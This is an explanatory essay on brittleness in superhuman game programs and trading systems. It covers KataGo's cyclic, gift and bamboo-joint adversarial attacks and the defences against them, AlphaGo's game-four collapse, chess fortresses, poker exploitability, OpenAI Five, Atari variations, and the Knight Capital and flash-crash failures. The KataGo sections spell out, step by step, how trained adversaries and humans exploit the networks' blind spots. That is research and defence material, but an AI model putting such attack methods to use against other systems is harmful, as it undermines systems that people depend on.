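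Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its opponent's, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People transferred the method much more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same server, a customised KataGo. He also won after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones, although a human professional given nine stones would expect to beat any opponent. Shin Jin-seo, by contrast, received two stones from KataGo and lost one game in three. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela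 Zero when each had 100,000 visits a move. Other players have used the trick against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the attack. Once the program has surrounded a living group, the attacker starts filling the liberties of the surrounding stones, even if counting liberties suggests that the attacker will lose the race. The program tends to play small, slack moves elsewhere, and the attacker can ignore many of its threats. The essay's title overstates the evidence, at least if "superhuman" refers to a stated measure and stated conditions. KataGo still beats every human who plays ordinary Go against it on even terms, but the attack shows that those conditions have to exclude people who know the trick.

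### Training on cyclic positions, and the gift attack

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with a ring already on the board. He picked these positions by hand from the adversary's games and added contrasting examples, such as the same ring with a different number of liberties. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 400 games against a May 2023 network playing at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer networks, and it won 47% of its games against them at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but built them along the middle of one side rather than in a corner. Its win rate against the old, undefended network fell from 97% to 56%.

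Tseng and colleagues attacked a stronger network from December 2023, which had had a year of this training. One new adversary won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits by creating almost the same ring each time. Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training, and the adversary's win rate against the May 2024 network dropped to 3%. Tseng's team then trained another adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games.

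They also found an attack that needs no ring. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both with a single stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone in return, but doing so here would recreate the position from before the gift, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary sets up the exchange so that it revives one of the adversary's dead groups, a severe loss for KataGo. This adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo had 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo had a few thousand. After Wu added the adversary's positions to KataGo's training, it won none of 200 games.

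The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives the superko rule as an input. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's article about the defences, Wu writes that changing the superko rule does not change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule almost never matters in real games, where the same shape often comes up harmlessly. His best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

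### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and its adversary in turn. They trained the undefended 2022 network until it beat the cyclic adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the defensive phases, KataGo played 18% of its games against the current adversary and the rest against itself.

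KataGo quickly learned each defence, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating the earlier ones. It seldom won every game, even though its opponents played terrible Go. The training also weakened its ordinary play by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, though it was still far above human level.

The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits. Every adversary in the series captured rings, which differed only in position, size and contents. A person who could beat one of these adversaries would almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo's defences against one did not carry over to the others in the same way.

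The researchers then trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It led KataGo to build rings containing bamboo joints, two parallel pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. A bamboo joint is normally very secure, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the defender can connect at the other. The adversary surrounded the ring and threatened to cut one of the joints. KataGo completed the connection, but this left the ring with only one liberty, and the adversary captured all of it on the next move. This worked in 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

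### A transformer network

KataGo's networks of that period were mainly convolutional. Each layer of a convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone generally has to pass through many layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer can relate any part of the board to any other. If KataGo's weakness came from processing the board piece by piece, a transformer might avoid it.

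Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play. At 65,536 visits per move, it was about as strong as a top professional. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other to Ryan Li, who played the Flying Dagger opening. The researchers did not have Wu's hand-picked positions for that opening, and their program developed much the same weakness as early versions of KataGo.

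The original cyclic adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where there is much less to keep track of. With 512 visits, it put White's chance of winning at about 80% in a position that Black was winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered that estimate to 1.7%.

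Here are the main results for all three defences. The last column gives the total training used to produce the adversary, including the training of any earlier adversary it was built from.

| KataGo version | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
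| December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Ring of nearly fixed shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024, trained on cyclic positions | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with bamboo joints | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring in the centre | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure looks high because the program was trained for only 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 40,000 for KataGo's network of May 2024. Adapting the existing adversary to the transformer took 409 GPU-days.

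Pelrine reproduced several of these attacks by hand. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the large ring. With the ring of nearly fixed shape, he needed more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo played without search. The transformer was the easiest to beat, even with 65,536 visits.

### Why KataGo misjudges a ring

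Wu's first explanation was that the network had learned a shortcut for counting liberties. It might pass the count from stone to stone along a group, which works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the count would return to where it started and the network would add the same liberties again, so a group in serious danger would look very safe.

Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They compared pairs of positions in which changing a stone or two broke the ring but left the best move and the safety of every group the same. KataGo evaluated the paired positions very differently, and the difference in its internal values was concentrated in a few channels, or sets of values, in one of the later layers. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels. This shows that the network responds to the ring itself, but it doesn't show that the network counts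 liberties twice.

The transformer's defeats show that the weakness does not require convolution, although convolution does favour local rules of this kind. Double counting could still be the cause, since a transformer could learn the same faulty method. The type of network may also affect how bad the problem is. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two designs in one network, and Tseng and colleagues report that this hybrid handled cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but still got some wrong. Tseng and colleagues' own transformer also became vulnerable at a higher level of play than a convolutional network they trained for comparison. A much deeper transformer might do better still.

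The leading explanation is now that the programs learn by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself encounters few rings, because neither side has any reason to make one. Wu argues in his comment on *Beyond the Board* that there are also far too many kinds of ring fight to learn from a few examples. The ring may be large or small, with or without an eye, and the group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. Self-play covers ordinary fights of similar complexity fairly well, but what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. The early effect of Wu's own training supports this. He started a few tenths of a percent of games from such positions, and within two months the network's judgements had shifted dramatically in many cases, according to a comment on the same 2023 essay.

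This account fits the evidence best, but nobody has isolated self-play as the cause. Every program that lost to the attack learned in broadly the same way, so a more general limit of neural networks could also explain the results. The nine-round experiment also counts against the simplest version of the theory, because KataGo played 18% of its training games against opponents unlike itself and still failed against the next one. If more varied opponents would fix the problem, KataGo would need to train against more than one new opponent at a time. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that train against a whole population of strategies, but they did not test them.

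A third suggested explanation, that KataGo's search doesn't look far enough ahead to detect the danger in time, cannot be the root of the problem. Search does affect how often the attack works, as the slower traps show, but the network misjudges these positions in the first place, so the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save the ring. This explanation doesn't account for the gift attack either. Wu describes that as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which is why a moderate amount of search usually fixes it.

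### The case for the defences

Training KataGo against attacks made it harder to beat. The original adversary won 72% of games against the undefended network at 10 million visits. Against the networks trained on cyclic positions or through the nine rounds, the highest win rate at 65,536 visits was 56%. Two of the adversaries trained against the nine-round version hardly ever won at 4,096 visits and had stopped improving. Extrapolating from their attack on the May 2023 network, Wang and colleagues guessed that a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits might take about 10,000 GPU-days, several times the compute used for the whole original attack. The difficulty did not rise steadily, though, since the large-ring adversary needed only 293 GPU-days of extra training to win 75% of its games against a later network.

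The experiments also favoured the attacker because the victim could not learn while the adversary trained against it. A human who lost a ring this way would probably learn from it within a few games. KataGo can also learn if someone trains it on the attack, and this takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defensive training took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and they suggest letting the victim update itself while an adversary is still learning to beat it.

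A program that changed every day would be a difficult target for an adversary that needs a million games of practice, but less of an obstacle to Pelrine, who needed three attempts and no access to the network. Most KataGo users also run a downloaded network that stays the same until they replace it.

### KataGo's networks in 2026

By August 2026 KataGo had released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that they play significantly stronger with the same amount of search and misread complicated fights less often. It gives no results against cyclic attacks. Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the positions that still give Go programs trouble.

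Tseng and colleagues' transformer is not a reliable guide to how vulnerable the new networks are, because it was trained far less and never from cyclic positions. Greater strength in ordinary games is not a reliable sign of lower vulnerability either. Both their transformer and the convolutional network they trained for comparison lost more often to the original adversary as they became stronger.

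## Failures in chess, poker, video games and AlphaGo's lost game

KataGo probably loses to rings because self-play hardly ever produces them. Other strong game programs have failed for different reasons, and different remedies have helped.

### AlphaGo's reply to move 78

AlphaGo had already won its match against Lee Sedol when they played the fourth game on 13 March 2016. Lee, playing White, took territory along the edges and let AlphaGo build a large area in the centre, which he then had to break into. At move 78 he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. According to 羊城晚报, the program's calculations had not included this move, and AlphaGo made a string of elementary mistakes before resigning.

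According to figures DeepMind's team gave afterwards, AlphaGo's network had put the chance of a human playing the wedge at about one in 10,000. When AlphaGo replied at move 79, its estimated chance of winning was still around 70%, and it did not fall sharply until about move 87.

The low probability matters because the search gives such moves very few visits. If two replies initially look equally good, but the network gives one a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.0001, the search formula gives the first about 3,000 visits before trying the second. AlphaGo was therefore unlikely to consider the wedge before it was played. The search did examine the position afterwards, but its predictions of what would follow remained wrong for several more moves.

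AlphaGo's moves after move 87 were worse than its original oversight. Several gave away points, and amateurs could see that they would not work. The usual explanation is that AlphaGo chose the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When every sound move seems to lose, that can be a move that works only if the opponent misses an obvious reply. KataGo also estimates the margin, so it has an incentive to keep a losing game close.

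The wedge surprised top professionals too, so AlphaGo's failure to anticipate it was not brittleness. Its collapse afterwards fits the definition better, because a competent player who falls behind does not start making moves that needlessly lose points. But the collapse happened in one game, and DeepMind never released the program, so nobody outside the company could test whether similar positions would cause it again.

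A stronger version of AlphaGo won 60 online games without a loss before it beat Ke Jie in 2017, so DeepMind's changes were enough for ordinary professional play. They may not have removed every blind spot, because programs built on the same method later lost to the cyclic attack, and DeepMind retired AlphaGo before anyone tried the attack on it.

### Chess positions that need an argument

In a chess fortress, the weaker side has set up a barrier that the stronger side cannot break, so the game is a draw however many extra pieces the stronger side has. People usually recognise a fortress by working out what can never change, such as a wall of blocked pawns. A chess program, or engine, mostly compares the positions it can reach, and in a fortress nearly all of these look good for the side with more pieces.

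The physicist Roger Penrose publicised an extreme example in 2017. White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can shuffle the king between light squares, where no bishop can attack it, and claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. An engine that relied on search alone would have to calculate 100 single moves ahead to find the draw.

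In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected 53 positions of this kind, including two by Penrose, variations on them and several fortresses. An engine had to search each position and estimate its result correctly. A quickly trained version of AlphaZero got fewer than 4% right. The researchers then started half of its self-play games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, and its score rose to 96%. It reached 100% when some of those games also started with the 50-move count well advanced, which made the draws easier to discover.

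To test how much of this was general understanding, the researchers held some positions back. After training on 36 randomly chosen positions, AlphaZero solved 15 of the other 17, many of which were variations on positions it had practised. They then trained it on everything except Penrose's original position and its variations, 17 positions in all, and it solved only 2 of them. Its training carried over to close variations on positions it had seen, but not to another position that people would solve by the same kind of argument.

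The researchers' main proposal was a team of different players. They trained ten within a single network, using an extra input to tell the network which player it was. Nine of them received a reward for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The size of the reward depended on

1 − (d / ℓ)³

where d is the distance between the two players' average piece placements and ℓ is a target distance. The expression is positive when the players are too alike, zero at the target and negative beyond it, so they had no reason to become eccentric at the cost of playing well. The remaining player trained only to win. On each puzzle all ten searched separately, and a rule that relied mainly on their estimates picked one answer.

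Here are the results after full training, with 100 million visits per position for the AlphaZero players. Stockfish is the leading conventional engine, and Crystal is a version of it with added code for detecting fortresses. Both engines had 20 minutes per move.

| Player | Penrose positions and fortresses (53) | Other puzzles chosen to defeat engines (15) | Puzzles from an online engine forum (200) |
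|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 45% | 30% | 66% |
| The team member trained only to win | 50% | 42% | 68% |
| Team, with one answer picked by rule | 50% | 42% | 78% |
| Team, if any member was right | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Stockfish 15 | 57% | 51% | 88% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 58% | 53% | 88% |

The team solved more positions than ordinary AlphaZero on all three sets. But on the fortresses, its chosen answers were no better than those of the one player trained only to win. The team often contained a player with the right answer, but the selection rule failed to pick it. The gain from 45% to 50% is also only two or three positions. The team did better in ordinary chess, where choosing a suitable player for each opening made it about 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero.

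Stockfish 15, one of the strongest engines of its time, got more than 40% of these positions wrong even with 20 minutes on each. It dates from 2022, and newer versions may do better. Crystal's special code helped most when time was short. At two minutes a move, Crystal solved 54% of the set and Stockfish solved 42%.

These failures are clear cases of brittleness. Zahavy and colleagues report that much weaker human players can solve most such puzzles. In one variation on a Penrose position, they added a piece that didn't change the idea for a human, but a web version of Stockfish had more difficulty because there were more moves to consider. The weakness matters little in ordinary games because such positions are rare, but a strong player can sometimes steer the game towards them. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura closed the position against Rybka, then the top engine, and offered sacrifices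 until it overreached and lost.

### Poker programs and the local best response

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players hold private cards, share a set of public cards and may bet any number of chips. The game has more than 10^160 decision points, so the leading programs of 2016 solved a much smaller version, which grouped similar hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. They computed a strategy close to equilibrium for the smaller game, meaning that no opponent could exploit it by much. They then translated that strategy back to the full game.

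These programs seemed closely matched. At the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winning margin in every match between the top three was less than 24 big blinds per 1,000 hands. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start each hand.) No program had yet beaten top professionals at this form of poker, so these programs were not superhuman.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested how exploitable the programs were. Their method, the local best response, has access to the program's strategy. It starts with every hand the program could hold as equally likely, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each action the program takes. It then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead, as if neither side would bet again. When there is no bet to match, it values a bet of a chips at

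F · pot + (1 − F) · [W · (pot + a) − (1 − W) · a]

where F is the probability that the program folds and W is the probability of winning if it calls. Suppose the pot is 10 chips, a bet of 10 makes the program fold 60% of the time, and the bettor wins 30% of the hands in which it calls. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10), or 5.6 chips. If the bettor's chance against all the program's possible hands is 45%, checking is worth 4.5, so the bluff is better.

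A poker player who folds every hand loses 750 big blinds per 1,000 hands, because the compulsory bet alternates between one big blind and half of one. The programs lost far more than that against a simple opponent.

| Program | Loss per 1,000 hands if the opponent may only call or fold | Loss per 1,000 hands if the opponent may use 56 bet sizes in the last two betting rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding every hand | 750 | 750 |
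| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

The figures are lower bounds on exploitability, measured in big blinds. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four, yet Slumbot had beaten it in the competition.

Much of the programs' losses came from grouping different hands together. They lost heavily even when the opponent used only standard bets that their strategies almost certainly covered. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished every hand but included only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all of a player's chips. The local best response lost 536 big blinds per 1,000 hands to this program when limited to those two sizes, but won 2,403 per 1,000 hands when it could use others.

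That last result comes closest to brittleness, because an experienced player can cope with an unusual bet size. The other losses are harder to classify. They show that the programs were exploitable, but a human expert would also lose to an opponent who knew the exact probability of each of the expert's actions with each possible hand, and nobody has measured by how much.

DeepStack and Libratus, two programs that beat professionals soon afterwards, relied less on a fixed strategy for a simplified game. DeepStack worked out a new strategy at each decision from the actual cards and the opponent's actual bet, using a neural network to estimate the value of later positions. Libratus started with a precomputed strategy, but later in each hand it solved the rest of the game in finer detail, taking into account the opponent's exact bet. These methods removed much of the rounding of cards and bets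 that had badly weakened the earlier programs.

DeepStack beat the local best response, which is good evidence that the change fixed the known weakness but does not prove that DeepStack was close to unexploitable. The program with two bet sizes had also beaten the local best response under one set of rules. When Lisý and Bowling computed the true best response under those rules, it beat that program by 90 big blinds per 1,000 hands. The change did work for unfamiliar bet sizes in general, because the new programs no longer needed to have prepared for each one.

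### OpenAI Five against the public

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's main building, the Ancient. Each player controls a character called a hero, and streams of computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards each base. On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. They played a restricted version with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and without some items.

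*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five trained by self-play for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions. OpenAI already had reason to worry that such training can miss some strategies. Its earlier program for one-against-one play beat top professionals in 2017, but visitors to a public event, who played over 1,000 games against it, found three reliable ways to win. One was to get the creeps, the game's computer-controlled soldiers, to chase a player around the map until the program's tower fell. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) also describes a professional who won by buying an unusual item early. The developers added that choice of items to the training, but expected the five-player game to need a system that could handle situations it had never seen.

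From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five. It won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 teams. Its wins included 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some before play had begun. Without those, it won 99.0% of 4,117 games.

The losses were unevenly spread. One team won ten games in a row, and according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), only three others won three in a row. Even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten straight only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the winning team had found an approach that worked repeatedly.

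ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team beat OpenAI Five. The players spread out, attacked buildings and avoided group fights, which Five was very good at. They killed Five's creeps before they reached the humans' base, because buildings are much harder to damage without creeps nearby. They also used invisibility to escape and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Five was slow to defend its Ancient.

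Self-play probably contributed to the weakness. Five relied heavily on large fights, and so did the copies it trained against, so it would rarely have faced a team that avoided them. Some of the weakness also came from the hand-written rules Five used to buy items. OpenAI's Greg Brockman called the scripted parts a weakness that training would not change. He thought Five could still learn to handle invisibility, but PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* had already reported trouble with invisible opponents at an earlier match in San Francisco, and the training after that match did not fix it.

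Five's response to this plan meets the definition of brittleness, because a competent human team that lost its base this way would defend it the next time. But the flaw was much harder to exploit than the one in KataGo. In *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found an easy exploit of the kind that defeats hand-programmed opponents. According to the article, 63% of the players who beat Five held the game's top rank. The public also had only four days to play against Five, and no copy of the program to practise on afterwards.

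OpenAI never tested a fix for this weakness. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, a team member posting as nadipity said the competitive part of the project would end after that weekend. OpenAI later trained a new version from scratch, using about a fifth of the computing power. It beat Five in more than 98% of games, but it never faced the players who had learned to avoid fights.

### Atari games made easier

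Researchers often test game-playing programs, or agents, on games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. By 2020 agents had beaten a human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set. Researchers usually train and test an agent on exactly the same game, so a high score doesn't show how well the agent would play if the game changed slightly.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) changed the games by overwriting values in the console's memory while they ran. They made more than 224 variations on 33 games, most of them meant to be no harder than the original. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In a version of Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone.

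The variation on Pong shows why such changes can hurt performance. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, the computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down. The researchers froze that paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This should make no difference to the agent's next shot, but its performance dropped because it had learned to use the opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball's height. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Diagrams of what influenced the agent's choices were misleading because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that it was tracking everything relevant.

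To compare agents across games, the researchers scaled each score as

(agent's score − random score) / (expert human's score − random score)

so 0 is no better than pressing buttons at random and 1 matches an expert. Across 17 games, every type of agent scored clearly lower on the variations than on the originals. IMPALA, an agent that plays from raw pixels, still stayed above the expert level on average. But on a set of 15 games with one variation each, its performance fell by more than half in 10 of them.

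About 130 people played the same 15 games. Each learned one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. People did much better on the variation in 11 games and clearly better in 2 more. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. Even in those two games, their performance dropped less than the agents' did. The agents had trained on 200 million frames per game, about 39 days of continuous play.

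The comparison with humans makes this strong evidence of brittleness, although two features of the study exaggerate the contrast. The researchers chose the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results do not show how often a random change would hurt performance. People also played the variation last, after the most practice, which could explain a modest human improvement but not why the agents got so much worse.

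As one possible remedy, Blüml and colleagues tried giving agents a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and colours, instead of raw pixels. As expected, colour changes then had little effect. An agent that made its decisions with a simple tree of rules lost less than 30% of its performance in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops, and an agent given the exact position of its opponent's paddle can still use that information for the wrong purpose.

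Taking moves away from an agent is a harsher change. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained a second program to remove legal actions from agents in small poker games and grid mazes. In the largest poker game, an agent that had been losing 0.09 a hand lost 3.00 when the program chose which actions to remove, and 0.63 when they were removed at random. In another of the poker games, further practice under the same restrictions did not help. The poker losses show that averages over random changes can greatly understate the damage done by deliberately chosen ones. They are not evidence of brittleness, because a person who could no longer fold a bad hand would also lose money, and the study has no human comparison.

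### The five failures compared

| System | What went wrong | Is it brittle? | What helped | Did the remedy carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | The search gave too little attention to an unlikely move, and play then collapsed | Not for missing the move; possibly for the collapse, but the evidence is one game | A stronger version in 2017 | To professional play; nobody ran a targeted attack |
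| AlphaZero and Stockfish on fortresses | They counted pieces as an advantage that could never be used | Yes | Practice from such positions; fortress-detection code; to a small extent, a diverse team | Practice carried over to close variations, but hardly at all to a different Penrose position |
| Poker programs, 2013–2016 | They grouped hands and bets too coarsely | For unusual bet sizes, probably; for the rest there is no human comparison | Solving the game afresh during play | Yes, to unfamiliar bet sizes; true exploitability remains unknown |
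| OpenAI Five, 2019 | It could not cope with a team that avoided fights and attacked buildings | Yes, though only strong players could exploit it | Nothing that OpenAI tested against the same strategy | Unknown |
| Atari agents, 2025 | They relied on features that stopped being useful when the game changed | Yes | Lists of objects in place of pixels | To changes of colour, but not to most changes in how a game works |

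## Automated trading: faster than people, and fragile

Computer programs carry out most of the trading in US shares, and a few have lost very large sums within minutes. People wrote the rules for most of these programs by hand, rather than having them learn from data, so their failures may have little to do with how learned skill generalises. They do superficially resemble KataGo's defeats, because in both cases a system that regularly outperformed people suddenly did something no competent person would have done.

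### Fast, tireless and mostly hand-written

Trading programs are superhuman in speed, volume and consistency. One program can send an order in less than a thousandth of a second, handle thousands of shares at once and apply its rule the same way every time. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the financial system, was a trader in the 1990s. In his 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, he recalled that he used to prepare several possible trades before the release of US employment figures and then race to send the right one. He said that no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

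A program's profits are not proof of good judgement, because it can earn them simply by reaching an out-of-date price before anyone else does.

Many of these programs only carry out decisions people have already made. An execution program receives an instruction such as "sell 100,000 shares" and splits it into small orders to move the price as little as possible. A market-making program offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Programmers can write rules for both jobs without machine learning. As Hall understood it in 2024, firms used neural networks to look for new trading signals, but then built those signals into simpler, more predictable programs.

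### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 one of its programs made millions of trades that nobody had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

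The program was a router that took in a customer's order, the parent, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges until it had traded the full amount. It still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence of steps. This broke Power Peg, but nobody noticed because Knight didn't retest it.

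In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would now run the new function, but on any server that still had the old code it would run Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to the router's servers over several days but missed one of the eight, and Knight had no rule that a second person should check the work.

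From about 8.01 that morning, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9.30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new code from the seven good servers, which started Power Peg on those too.

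In about 45 minutes, the old code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 19,000 per order. Knight traded more than 397 million shares, about 147,000 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions caused the loss, about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

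None of Knight's safeguards could stop the router. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount. Staff monitored the firm's positions on a screen that did not show the limits and was slow to update when trading was heavy. A cap on order prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. The SEC gave the example of a missing check that would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

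The mistake was basic, since a clerk filling an order for 500 shares knows to stop at 500. If Knight's staff had been trading by telephone, the same confusion might have led to a few dozen bad trades before someone questioned them.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The programs involved in the crash of 6 May 2010 seem to have worked as their designers intended. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $50,000 at the time. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because it gains on the contracts if the shares fall.

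The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report on the crash later that year. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its account at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already unusually volatile, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. It took no account of the price or of how long the sale should last.

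Volume is normally a reasonable guide to how much a market can absorb, because heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers. It can also mean that traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose other traders exchange B contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract the program sells then changes hands k more times. If the program sells s contracts a minute, total volume is B + (1 + k)·s. Setting s to 9% of this gives

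s = 0.09·B / (1 − 0.09·(1 + k))

If nobody passes the contracts on, k is 0 and the program sells at about 10% of B. If each contract changes hands five more times, the program sells at about 20% of B, although no new buyer has appeared. Once k is above about ten, the formula has no stable answer and the program sells faster every minute. The real market was more complicated, but the joint report described this kind of feedback.

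WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* summarises the sequence. For the first nine minutes, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell constantly and hold each position briefly) bought much of what the fund was selling. Over the next three minutes they sold aggressively, volume rose, and the fund's program sold faster. For another minute and a half they mostly traded with one another. By 2.45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level.

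An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3.08 p.m. the E-mini was almost back to its starting price.

The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but the programs stopped together and left the market with hardly any buyers or sellers. Some brokers that normally filled customers' orders themselves sent them to the exchanges instead. There, sell orders ran into stub quotes, placeholder prices far from the market at which nobody expects to trade. Some shares changed hands for a penny or less and others for $100,000. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 level.

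According to the joint report, the same fund company had earlier made a sale of similar size, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, but the selling program sold as many in about 20 minutes on 6 May. Someone selling by hand would probably have slowed down when the price collapsed, so the volume rule meets the definition of brittleness, at least if the regulators were right about its part in the crash.

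### Did high-frequency traders make it worse?

Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data for answering this, covering every regular E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3 to 6 May and identifying the accounts on both sides. They used the three days before the crash to pick out intermediaries, accounts that never built up a large position and kept returning to their usual level. They classed the most active intermediaries as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers, then compared each group's holdings with the price, second by second.

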